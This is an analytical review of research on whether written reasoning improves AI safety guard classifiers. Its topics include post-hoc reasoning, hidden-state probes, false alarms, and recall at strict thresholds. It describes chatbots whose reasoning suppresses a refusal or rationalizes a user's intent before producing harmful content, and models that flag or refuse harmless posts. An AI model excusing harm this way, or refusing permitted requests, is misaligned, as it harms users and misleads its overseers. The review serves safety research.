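If direct verdicts are poor because the model had too little training in giving them, a model trained to answer both with and without reasoning should give better ones. The dual-mode models in *Safety Through Reasoning* are a test of this. The researchers trained them with reasoning on a random half of the examples and without it on the other half. A marker in the prompt indicated which mode to use.

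The dual-mode Llama had an average F1 of 84.7% in direct mode and 84.6% in reasoning mode, both higher than the label-only model's 83.2%. So training on explanations may have improved the model's direct verdicts, but writing out the reasoning during classification did not raise the average further. On the custom policies, though, reasoning mode scored slightly higher than direct mode, at 86.8% against 85.5%.

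By contrast, writing out the reasoning seemed to help Gemma, whose dual-mode version scored 81.6% in direct mode and 83.0% in reasoning mode. The direct score was again higher than the label-only model's, by 0.9 points.

The Granite Guardian models also offer both modes, and they do slightly worse on safety when they reason. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* (2025) reports an overall F1 of 81% without thinking and 79% with it. *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, published with the next version in April 2026, reports 79% and 78%. IBM rounds these scores to whole percentages and doesn't say how much they vary, so the one-point difference in the newer model could easily be noise. Still, both versions scored lower with thinking, which makes a hidden benefit from it less likely.

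IBM recommends thinking mode for users who want a readable justification and non-thinking mode for those who want a quick verdict. It does not claim in this recommendation that thinking mode is more accurate.

Reasoning did slightly better at checking answers against documents, as it did with Chegini and colleagues' models. Thinking raised the average accuracy of both Granite versions by 0.4 points on that task, with each class weighted equally. But it didn't help the newer version apply criteria supplied by users. It lowered accuracy by about two points on each of three tests of whether a reply met requirements such as a particular format. These requirements are very different from CoSA's policies, which change what counts as harmful, but the results suggest that an unfamiliar rule isn't enough on its own to make reasoning useful.

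### Prompts that are plainly harmful

SimpleSafetyTests comes closest to testing explicit harm alone, and every classifier in these studies that took the test scored at least 99%.

| Classifier | F1, direct | F1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 99.0% | – |
| GuardReasoner-1B | – | 99.0% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *Safety Through Reasoning* | 100% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, *Safety Through Reasoning* | 100% | 99.0% |
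| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99% | 99% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 100% | 100% |

All 100 prompts are harmful, so an F1 of 99.0% means the model caught 98 of them. In both Nvidia comparisons, the label-only model caught all 100 and the reasoning model missed about two. That is too few to show that reasoning causes misses, but reasoning could not have improved accuracy here because the label-only models made no mistakes.

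None of the common test sets isolates plainly harmless text, even though most of what people send to a chatbot is presumably harmless. Another result from *Safety Through Reasoning* gives a rough idea of how much moderation data is easy. A trained reasoning guard classified each example in WildGuardMix four times and was right all four times on 85% of them. These were training examples, so the model may have found them easier than new text.

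Na argues that reasoning adds so little because harmful and harmless texts are almost linearly separable. An encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers gives the text a single score. The texts are almost linearly separable if one set of weights puts nearly all harmful texts above a cut-off score and nearly all harmless texts below it.

Na measured how well such a score works by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The encoder's AUC was 0.926, so it scored the harmful text higher in about 93 of every 100 pairs. Na concludes that one pass through the encoder is enough to make the decision, with no further steps for written reasoning to work through.

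This conclusion is only partly justified. LeanGuard's verdicts come from this same kind of weighted sum, and training shaped the encoder's numbers so that the sum gives the right verdict. If LeanGuard is accurate, those numbers have to be separable to about the same degree, so the AUC adds little to the F1 score. The AUC does show that the encoder can do most of the necessary computation without generating any reasoning text, but it doesn't show that the decision is simple, because the encoder does a great deal of calculation before it produces those numbers.

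The AUC also implies that about 7% of pairs are in the wrong order, and reasoning could help with those. Some may have wrong labels, which reasoning wouldn't fix, while others may take several steps to judge. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that combine several rules or require looking something up, and suggests that current test sets may contain too few such cases to show the benefit. Llama's gain on CoSA fits that prediction, but Granite's results on user-supplied criteria don't.

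## Why does written reasoning often leave the verdict unchanged?

A guard model can score the same with and without reasoning either because its verdicts stay the same or because reasoning fixes about as many errors as it introduces. Na argues that the verdicts stay the same because the model picks a label as it reads the text, and the chain-of-thought only justifies that label. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

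If a user asks how to commit a crime without leaving evidence, a post-hoc classifier would favour "harmful" before writing anything. It might then write that the request concerns a crime and that hiding evidence would help the user escape the police. Both statements are true and relevant, but the verdict would have been the same without them.

Researchers had found signs of this in general-purpose models by 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues showed that hinting at an answer in the text could shift a model's answers, though its reasoning never mentioned the hint. Lanham and colleagues proposed cutting the reasoning off partway to measure how much the answer depends on the rest, a test that *LIFT* (2025) also uses.

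### Does new reasoning lead to a new verdict?

If the reasoning determined the verdict, different reasoning should sometimes produce a different verdict. To test this, Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning for the same input several times and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs.

A majority vote hides some of the variation, because a guard that outputs "harmful" in seven chains out of ten will usually have a stable majority. A later study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), avoids this by comparing chains in pairs. Na resampled the guard from *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), which handles images as well as text, five times per item. Two chains for the same item led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time on text and 7.8% on images.

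So the verdict rarely depends on which chain the model writes. That doesn't show that the verdict would be the same with no chain. A model that multiplies 37 by 48 step by step may reach 1,776 every time because its working is reliable, yet get it wrong when it has to answer at once. On plainly harmful text, stable verdicts are even weaker evidence about whether the chain matters, because a competent classifier should reach the right label whether or not it relies on its reasoning.

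Na also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of the reasoning and the correctness of the verdict, and treats a direct verdict as the limiting case in which the reasoning has zero length. But the guard wrote about 238 tokens (words or word fragments) per verdict, so zero is probably well outside the range Na measured. If the guard also wrote longer reasoning for harder items, the correlation could hide a real benefit from length.

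Reasoning can correct a large share of a model's mistakes even if it changes few verdicts. In a formal argument, Na assumes that the final verdict matches the model's first verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, and concludes that reasoning overturns a wrong first verdict with probability at most ε. That limit applies to the share of all items, so the share of wrong verdicts overturned can be higher than ε. In the invented test of 1,000 items, direct mode made 65 mistakes. If reasoning changed 5.08% of the verdicts, or about 51, it could in principle correct more than three-quarters of those mistakes.

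A more direct test is to remove the reasoning from the same guard and compare verdicts. Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama scored 3.6 points higher with reasoning, which implies that at least about 3.6% of its verdicts changed. That share may be inflated because the model wasn't trained to give verdicts without reasoning.

### Is the verdict there before the reasoning?

Na's other test uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token as it writes. Na fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict a "harmful" verdict from the hidden state at the point of the verdict, then applied it to states early and midway through the reasoning. The probe's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both at the early point and at the verdict. Na concludes that the model had settled on its verdict before it wrote the chain of thought.

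The numbers don't establish that. The earliest reading was taken after the model had started writing its reasoning, and 0.67 is far from certain. An average can also stay flat while the readings for individual items move in opposite directions. The claim depends on how many items had an early reading that matched the final verdict, which Na doesn't report.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a more careful version of this experiment on general-purpose models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They asked five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained probes on the hidden state just before the reasoning began and used AUC to measure how well the probes predicted each model's eventual answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

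| Question | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | −10.4 to +11.8 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | +7.4 to +11.2 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

Judging social behaviour is the closest of these tasks to moderation. There, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, and reasoning barely changed accuracy. This supports Na's hypothesis better than Na's own probe does. But reasoning can help even when the answer is predictable. On the sport questions, the probe for the largest model had an AUC of 0.956, and reasoning raised that model's accuracy by 11.2 points.

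Cox and colleagues also pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. The models sometimes wrote false statements to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the pushes continued throughout the reasoning and the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the hidden state before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

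Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning had a much larger effect on the anachronism questions, changing more than half of every model's answers. A model's answer can therefore be set before the reasoning is written and still change if the reasoning supports a different one.

Models also seem to decide earlier on easier questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b partway through their reasoning and made them answer. On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, even the earliest answers usually matched the final ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the earliest answers matched much less often, and agreement rose gradually as the reasoning continued. A guard model might likewise recognise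 explicit harm at once but work out its verdict on ambiguous text as it writes.

Boppana and colleagues also found that ordinary linear probes on single hidden states predicted the final answer little better than chance, so they needed a probe that combined the states across the text. Their questions had four possible answers and their chains were longer than a guard's, but the result is another reason to be cautious about Na's readings.

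### Can reasoning help without adding information?

Na also considers an argument from information theory. Let X be the input, R the reasoning and Y the correct label. The model generates R from X, perhaps with some randomness independent of Y. R therefore contains no information about Y beyond what X provides, or in symbols, I(Y; R | X) = 0.

The same equation holds for arithmetic. The numbers 37 and 48 determine their product, so writing out the steps adds no information, but it makes the product much easier to find. The equation doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer, and a model can do only a limited amount before it writes its first word. Na acknowledges this and calls the argument weak, so the evidence for post-hoc reasoning comes from the two experiments.

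A guard can also do extra computation without writing it out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in hidden states and can reconstruct a written explanation on request. In six of nine settings, it picked out the unsafe words in a prompt better than the text-reasoning guard used to train it. Some guards may therefore not need the text, even if the computation behind it is useful.

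### Explanations written for a known answer

Post-hoc reasoning would be unsurprising, given how developers make the training data. The prompt printed in *GuardReasoner-VL* gives the model the correct labels, with instructions to keep its result consistent with them and not to mention them. Liu and colleagues likewise told GPT-4o to keep its reasoning consistent with the conclusion when they made the data for the original GuardReasoner. A model that writes explanations this way has the label from the start, so it can work toward that label from the first step and never has to correct a wrong guess.

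The training loss has two parts. If X now stands for everything the guard reads, then:

−log P(R, Y | X) = −log P(R | X) − log P(Y | X, R)

The first part rewards the guard for predicting the explanation. Explanations for harmful and harmless items probably diverge within a sentence or two, so the guard can predict them well only if it classifies the item early. The second part rewards it for predicting the label from the finished explanation, which is easy when the explanation always agrees with the label. Together they should train the guard to classify the item early and keep that classification.

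After GuardReasoner's first training stage, different reasoning chains still led to different verdicts on some hard cases, which suggests that the first stage doesn't fix every verdict in advance. Liu and colleagues used these cases in the second stage, collecting about 23,000 pairs of right and wrong answers for the 1-billion-parameter version. Training on these pairs should leave fewer items where the verdict depends on the chain.

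Even a trained guard's verdict doesn't always follow from its reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports guards that identified a harm in their reasoning and then labelled the text harmless, and others that found no harm but labelled the text harmful. Such mismatches would be expected if the model sometimes forms its verdict separately from its reasoning, although some could be simple slips.

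Wang and colleagues reduced these contradictions by filtering out poor explanations and training the guard to tie its verdict more closely to its reasoning. The second step raised the average F1 of their 7-billion-parameter guard by only 0.5 points on prompts and 0.9 points on replies. Making the reasoning and verdict agree barely improves accuracy if the reasoning is wrong about as often as the verdict.

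### Does thinking change a decision to refuse?

More detailed measurements exist for models that answer users' requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. These models decide whether to help or refuse, while separate guard models label text as harmful or harmless, so the results apply to guard models only by analogy.

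The researchers used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them adversarial, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many chosen because they tend to trigger refusals. Four guard models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. Complying with a harmful prompt roughly corresponds to a miss, and refusing a harmless one corresponds to a false alarm.

A probe on the first hidden state of the thinking predicted the eventual decision with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76% to 88%. A similar predictor given only the first word did little better than chance for most models. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This is much better evidence of an early decision than Na's flat average, but the probe still failed to predict a substantial share of decisions.

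In a test that Na's resampling leaves out, Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority decisions. Thinking left the decision unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where it changed decisions, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with thinking on, while gpt-oss tended to refuse more.

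They also cut each chain of thinking at several points and sampled eight final replies from each cut. When they kept only the first 20% of the thinking, two replies from the same cut disagreed at most about 10% of the time. The researchers conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. This conclusion follows if the model resumed thinking after the cut. If it answered immediately, the early answers agreed with one another but could still differ from the answer after full thinking.

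In 15% to 34% of chains, the thinking appeared to change direction, for example from raising safety concerns to planning a helpful reply. For each of these swings, the researchers generated 100 replies from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the replies already fell on one side. But samples of 100 can miss a ten-point shift when replies are evenly split, so some of the other swings may have had an effect.

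Six training methods meant to improve safety reasoning changed the models' behaviour much more, but none improved both measures for any model. These are three of the larger changes:

| Model and training method | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

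Ri and colleagues conclude that training mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. But requiring both error rates to improve is a strict standard. The average of the two rates fell from 46% to 38% for Qwen and from 46% to 34% for Olmo, so those models may have become both more cautious and better at telling the prompts apart. For gpt-oss, the average rose from 36% to 43%.

Training also did not consistently increase the number of swings that affected the outcome. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on its own reasoning, reduced these swings and did not change how predictable the decision was from the first hidden state. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use reasoning from other sources, largely preserved the number of these swings and made the decision harder to predict at the start, lowering the probe's AUC by 0.11.

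GuardReasoner also learned from another model's explanations, so that last result suggests that such training doesn't always make a model decide at the start of its reasoning. But a guard model's explanations are only a few steps long, so it has much less text in which to change its verdict.

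## How does reasoning turn a correct verdict into a wrong one?

A model that reasons can abandon a correct verdict because it finds danger in harmless text (a false alarm) or an innocent reading of harmful text (a miss). Researchers have measured false alarms more closely, but misses may be the bigger problem. In Llama-3-8B without safety training, reasoning removed most of the false alarms but probably caused many more misses than it prevented.

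### A false alarm, word by word

Chegini and colleagues tracked the probability this model gave to "unsafe" as it reasoned about a harmless prompt from ToxicChat. The probability started at 9%, so an immediate verdict would have been correct. As the reasoning went on, the probability rose to 99%, and the model flagged the prompt.

To get these readings, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and scored the verdict in their usual way. If x is the instructions and the text to classify, r₁ to rₜ are the tokens of reasoning so far, and c is the fixed string that opens the verdict field, the score is:

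pₜ = P(Unsafe | x, r₁…rₜ, c) / [P(Unsafe | x, r₁…rₜ, c) + P(Safe | x, r₁…rₜ, c)]

Each reading shows how the model would have labelled the prompt if its reasoning had ended there.

This example doesn't fit Na's account, in which the model picks a label as it reads and then justifies it. The probability of "unsafe" started at 9%, so the model seems to have reached its verdict while it was writing. But we can't tell from the readings which step was at fault. Once a model has written that a prompt is dangerous, "unsafe" is the obvious label, so its probability would rise whether that sentence caused the mistake or only stated a judgement the model had formed a few tokens earlier.

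Chegini and colleagues also averaged these readings over all the false alarms in each of four settings: Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on safety, Llama-3-8B on checking answers against documents, and their fine-tuned Llama on safety. In every setting, the average probability of the wrong label rose steadily and ended close to 1. They conclude that reasoning systematically inflates a model's confidence in its errors.

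The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because they include only the items that the model got wrong after reasoning, so every one of those curves had to end above 50%. They leave out harmless prompts for which the probability of "unsafe" started high and reasoning brought it below 50%.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Most of the false alarms in Llama-3-8B's average probably did not start as correct verdicts. Reasoning cleared 705 of the model's original 1,095 false alarms and added 63, so only about one in seven of the remaining 453 was new. Direct mode had already misclassified the other 390, and a rising curve on those items means only that the model's confidence in the wrong verdict increased. This increase doesn't change the verdict at the default threshold, but it matters when false alarms must be rare.

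On harmless text, reasoning corrected 11 wrong verdicts for every correct verdict it turned wrong. The fall in the model's overall accuracy must therefore come from harmful text, and the published figures allow an estimate of that loss. The nine test sets hold 14,485 items in total. Weighting the model's accuracy on each set by the set's size, listed earlier, reproduces its reported average in both modes.

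| Llama-3-8B, no safety training | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong verdicts (estimated) | 2,900 | 3,230 |
| False alarms (reported) | 1,095 | 453 |
| Misses (the difference) | 1,800 | 2,780 |

By this estimate, reasoning added about 975 misses and removed 642 false alarms. The published error rates for other models imply that about 5,700 of the items are harmful, so recall would have fallen from about 69% to about 52%.

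These are inferences. Chegini and colleagues discuss counts only for harmless text and don't report this model's recall at the default threshold. The estimate also assumes that the counts and the accuracy figures cover the same items.

The results for individual test sets mostly support it. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points on OpenAI Moderation and 0.6 points on ToxicChat, where most items are harmless. It fell on the other seven sets, furthest on Aegis (9.2 points), where almost two-thirds of the items are harmful. The XSTest replies fit less well, since most are harmless and accuracy still fell by 3.6 points.

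One of the nine sets, WildGuardTest, may have the wrong labels. The published error rates imply that about 44% of its replies count as harmful, close to the share among its prompts. That would be surprising if the labels describe the replies, because refusing a harmful prompt is harmless. If the researchers scored replies by the labels of their prompts, some of the apparent misses were correct verdicts on refusals. But this can't explain the whole loss, because accuracy still falls by about 1.8 points without that set.

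The wording of the prompt could explain some of the new misses. For user prompts, the reasoning instructions include a sample explanation for each verdict. The safe sample says the prompt "asks for educational information about historical events", and the unsafe one mentions a request for "instructions for illegal or harmful activities". A model that imitates these samples may describe a harmful prompt as educational, or label a hateful statement safe because it doesn't request instructions. The direct prompt contains no sample explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the samples. Running the reasoning prompt with different samples, or with none, would help separate them.

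### The opposite shift after fine-tuning

After Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data, reasoning caused many more false alarms on two sets of replies. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Replies from | Items | Wrong verdicts, direct | Wrong verdicts, reasoning | False alarms, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 446 | 19 | 68 | 66 |
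| HarmBench | 602 | 100 | 175 | 145 |

The classifier made 19 mistakes on XSTest when it answered directly. Even if all 19 were false alarms, it raised more than three times as many when it reasoned first, and it then missed only two of the harmful replies. On HarmBench, the classifier flagged 44% of the harmless replies when it reasoned first.

The XSTest replies answer prompts that sound alarming, such as the question about killing a frozen Python process. A guard that reasons may use its few steps on the prompt and then judge a harmless reply unsafe because the prompt sounded alarming. This is only a guess, since Chegini and colleagues don't analyse the explanations behind these errors.

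Reasoning doesn't always have this effect on XSTest. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, reasoning helped another fine-tuned Llama of the same size on the same kind of replies. That study used different training data and explanations, and a separate label-only model. So the direction of the errors seems to depend on what the model learned to write. Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning raised their fine-tuned model's accuracy on OpenAI Moderation from 66.6% to 81.4%.

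### How explanations excuse harm

The most detailed descriptions of reasoning that excuses harm come from studies of models that answer requests. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,018 chains of reasoning in which four open models produced harmful or partly harmful content, and gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels for its role in the chain. Three labels have close equivalents in classification.

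| Pattern | In a model that answers requests | What a classifier might do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Recognises that it should refuse, then continues | Identifies a violation, then passes the text |
| Constraint reframing | Recasts the request as permissible | Decides that the rule doesn't apply |
| Intent rationalization | Gives the user a benign motive to justify helping | Assumes that the author is joking or wants to educate |

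A sentence's role can depend on what follows it. Kakkar and colleagues give the example of a remark that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution, which acknowledges a risk when it comes before a refusal but is an empty disclaimer when it comes before harmful instructions. A classifier's explanation can be just as misleading, because a mention of danger doesn't determine which label will follow.

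*HarmThoughts* can't show how often reasoning goes wrong this way, because the researchers kept only chains that had turned out harmful. People labelled just 691 of the sentences, to define and check the categories, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set. A classifier also lacks a chatbot's incentive to find a request acceptable. Chatbots are rewarded in training for being helpful, but a classifier gains nothing by pleasing whoever wrote a post.

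Classifiers show versions of these patterns in studies of hate speech and harmful memes. The most blatant example is in *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection with explanations. A Llama model correctly wrote that a post used a slur in a way that "attacks and demeans this group" and that this met the definition of hate speech. Its next sentence began with "Therefore" but labelled the post "Normal".

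In other cases, the explanation is wrong and the label follows from it. *Read as You See* (2025), which tests small models on memes, describes a meme that annotators had marked as harmful to President Biden. The model identified the LGBTQ+ community as the target and labeled the meme harmless. It also misclassified a meme about vegans because its written guidelines were mainly about LGBTQ+ issues and it didn't extend them to another group. This is close to constraint reframing, although the model may have followed its guidelines too literally.

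Humour can also lead models to read harmful content as innocent. On the Arabic memes in *AHA-Memes* (2026), models took implicit sectarian, religious or misogynistic attacks for jokes or satire and labelled them as not hateful. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mistake by GPTSafeGuard, a 20-billion-parameter guard, which treated a fictional, comic framing as benign in its explanation and passed unsafe text. Some of the prompts in *TRACE* are deliberate attacks, so the framing may have been meant to hide the harm.

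None of these examples shows that reasoning caused the mistake, because none includes a correct direct verdict on the same item. *AHA-Memes* compares direct and chain-of-thought classification overall. Chain-of-thought helped larger models distinguish the finer categories of meme, but it hurt a smaller model, Gemini-3.5-flash, when the reasoning was in Arabic.

Models also have trouble with intent in general. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked models to apply separate rules about offensive wording and the author's intent. On one set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the comments that broke the wording rule but only 25% of those that broke the intent rule. The reference labels came from another model's scores, though they mostly agreed with human judgements on a sample of 200. The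 study didn't compare reasoning with direct mode, so some of the excuses in written explanations may reflect a weakness that both modes share.

### Does the model notice the harm first?

A classifier whose reasoning identifies a harm but then dismisses it needs a different fix from one that never identifies the harm. The largest audit of these two failures comes from *GuardianBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise hazards in instructions to robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. An automatic judge, GPT-5.2, read the explanations behind 19,136 wrong verdicts.

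In 93.1% of these cases, the verdict matched the risk assessment in the model's explanation. The remaining 6.9% were contradictions like the one in *SMARTER*. In only 5.3% of missed hazards did the model describe an unsafe risk and then approve the action. Contradictions were more common among false warnings. In 15.3% of those, the model found no serious risk but still raised an alarm.

*GuardianBench* interprets the results as a sign that models mostly overlook the decisive detail. If the same is true in moderation, making a guard's label agree with its explanation would fix only a small share of its misses. That fits the small gains Wang and colleagues got from doing this with ConsisGuard.

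But the audit may undercount excuses. If an explanation mentions a hazard but treats it as acceptable in context and approves the action, as in constraint reframing, the audit would count it as consistent. The 5.3% covers only cases in which the explanation still described the action as unsafe, so successful excuses would be among the other 94.7%. The audit also covered physical hazards, not hateful or criminal text, and the models didn't have to judge an author's motive.

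It's also hard to tell from an explanation what determined a verdict. Wu and colleagues asked 18 guards to quote the passage that supported each decision. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did this best, and it scored an F1 of 88.3% for judging prompts. But its quotations matched the reference passages with an F1 of only 11.7%, measured over words or word fragments. The true figure is probably higher, because more than one passage can be good evidence for a verdict. Still, a guard can evidently reach the right label without being able to point to the expected reason, and its stated reason for a wrong label may be no more reliable.

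### Breaks in both directions

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) comes closest to counting how often a written explanation turns a correct verdict about hate into a wrong one. It compared a classifier that saw only the post with one that also received background written by a language model. Like a chain-of-thought, this background gives the classifier generated text to consider before it decides, although it isn't the classifier's own reasoning.

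With the background, the classifier missed 158 hateful posts (3.6% of the test set) that it had caught before, and flagged 187 harmless posts (4.4%) that it had passed. Together, these new errors affected about one post in twelve. The figures don't include errors that the background corrected, so they don't show whether it did more harm than good.

Many of the new misses were explicitly hateful posts with long background text. The study suggests that the classifier treated the combined text as a description of hate instead of an expression of it. A short insult followed by several paragraphs on the history of a slur looks more like an encyclopedia entry than an attack. Chain-of-thought could similarly cause a guard to miss plainly harmful text, since guards usually write their reasoning in a neutral, analytical tone. But a guard that reasons has also been trained or instructed to judge the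 original text, which should help it distinguish that text from its own reasoning.

The opposite happened in the new false alarms. One post warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right internet movement, could ruin a person's life. The language model added a long account of groypers and their hateful ideas, and the classifier then flagged the warning as hate. The prompt had instructed the language model to relate the background information to potential hate speech, which biased it towards finding some. A guard's instructions can create the same bias if they call only for reasons a text might be unsafe.

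In *Explain the Flag* (2026), human reviewers read explanations from two hate-speech detection systems, one built on Claude and the other on Llama models. Explanations for misclassified texts tended to add details to justify the decision, some of them irrelevant, and reviewers noted that some explanations overstated how toxic the text was. This matches the systems' general tendency to flag too much, and it could also be a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

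The evidence that reasoning changes the label is clearer in satire detection, because *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought on the same 2,072 sentences. RoLlama, a Romanian version of Llama 3.1 8B, labeled 64.8% of them satire when it answered directly and 80.4% when it used chain-of-thought. Its F1 fell from 61.6% to 50.4% with chain-of-thought.

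The researchers read the reasoning for sentences whose label had switched. In one, the speaker could imagine many applications for a revolutionary invention. RoLlama's reasoning was that "a high level of optimism and positivity is associated with satire", and it labelled the sentence satirical despite also noting that it lacked context. It treated a loose association as a rule. A guard model might make the same mistake with a harmless mention of knives or medication. The other open models in the study didn't lose accuracy in this way, so the problem may be specific to RoLlama.

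RoLlama's reasoning about optimism may also have drifted from the question. *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation under changing rules, hypothesizes that such drift explains the lower scores with thinking on. Neither those scores nor these isolated examples establish this explanation.

### Do thinking models flag harmless posts?

Most of these false alarms involve text that is at least close to something harmful, but *ModerationBench* also tests plainly harmless posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built it from 4,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. Of these, 1,000 came from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government agencies, and human annotators found nothing harmful in any of them.

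The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads text and images, flagged 22.3% of these safe posts in one experiment. The researchers report that this was more than double the rate of any other model under the same conditions, including the non-thinking version, which must therefore have flagged less than 11.2%. That is a large difference on text and images that should be easy to judge. But the two versions are separate models, and their training may differ in more than whether they think.

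The result also depended heavily on the prompt. In this experiment, the models received only short definitions of the prohibited content and randomly chosen examples of past decisions. The examples were ten posts that Bluesky had moderated for each kind of violation, and ten safe posts for contrast. They wouldn't all fit into one prompt, so each open model judged a post in three separate calls, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content. The call for sexual content included 40 moderated posts and only ten safe ones.

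A post counted as flagged if any of its three calls returned a violation, so each safe post had three chances to be wrongly flagged. If the calls were independent and each wrongly flagged 8% of safe posts, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. So the thinking model may have made far fewer mistakes per call than the headline figure suggests. But the other open models were tested the same way, so this procedure can't explain the gap between the two Qwen versions.

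Models that don't think before answering can do even worse. Llama 4 Scout, one such model, flagged 30.9% of the safe posts when Majumdar and colleagues gave it examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review. That was the highest rate for any model in the experiments with examples. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that also answers without thinking, flagged 15.3% of the safe posts with its own categories and 4.5% with Bluesky's policy.

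The problem almost disappeared when Majumdar and colleagues gave the models written rules instead of examples. The rules consisted of Bluesky's definitions, its community guidelines and detailed notes on what each rule covers. Two reasoning models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, then flagged none of the safe posts. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6, also flagged none. The notes include explicit exceptions, for example that crude language is allowed when it is aimed at a situation instead of a person. A model that reasons with those exceptions has less need to guess which posts are allowed.

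## Why does reasoning catch less harm when false alarms must be rare?

A service that can tolerate very few false alarms has to set a high threshold, where a classifier usually catches much less harm when it reasons than when it answers directly. All nine models that Chegini and colleagues tested on safety had lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning, even though seven of them were more accurate with it. Reasoning pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, so a false alarm can score as high as a correct flag, and then no threshold separates them.

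### From a label's probability to a threshold

As before, a text's score is the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe" as the next word. Direct mode takes this score before any reasoning, so it reflects the model's uncertainty about the text. In reasoning mode, the score is taken after the chain is finished and reflects only the uncertainty that remains, which is small if the chain ends with the conclusion that the text is dangerous.

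With 1,000 harmless items, a 1% limit allows ten false alarms, so researchers place the threshold at the eleventh-highest harmless score and flag only items that score above it.

Only the order of the scores matters here. If a model doubled its log-odds on every item, its scores would be more confident, but the same items would rank highest and recall wouldn't change. Na makes this point about rescaling. So overconfidence alone can't explain the loss of recall. Reasoning must also change the order of the items or give many of them the same score.

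Take a new invented test with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful items.

| Mode | Score | Harmless items | Harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Above 0.8 | 10 | 60 |
| Direct | 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 25 |
| Direct | Below 0.5 | 960 | 15 |
| Reasoning | Above 0.999 | 0 | 5 |
| Reasoning | Exactly 0.999 | 15 | 85 |
| Reasoning | Below 0.5 | 985 | 10 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, reasoning catches 90 harmful items with 15 false alarms, while direct mode catches 85 with 40 false alarms. Accuracy is 97.7% with reasoning and 95.0% without.

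Limiting false alarms to 1% reverses the result. In direct mode, a threshold of 0.8 catches 60 harmful items and gives ten false alarms, the most allowed. In reasoning mode, 85 harmful items and 15 harmless ones score 0.999, so any threshold that catches those harmful items gives at least five false alarms too many. The threshold has to be above 0.999, which catches only five harmful items. If the limit were 1.5%, recall with reasoning would rise from 5% to 90%.

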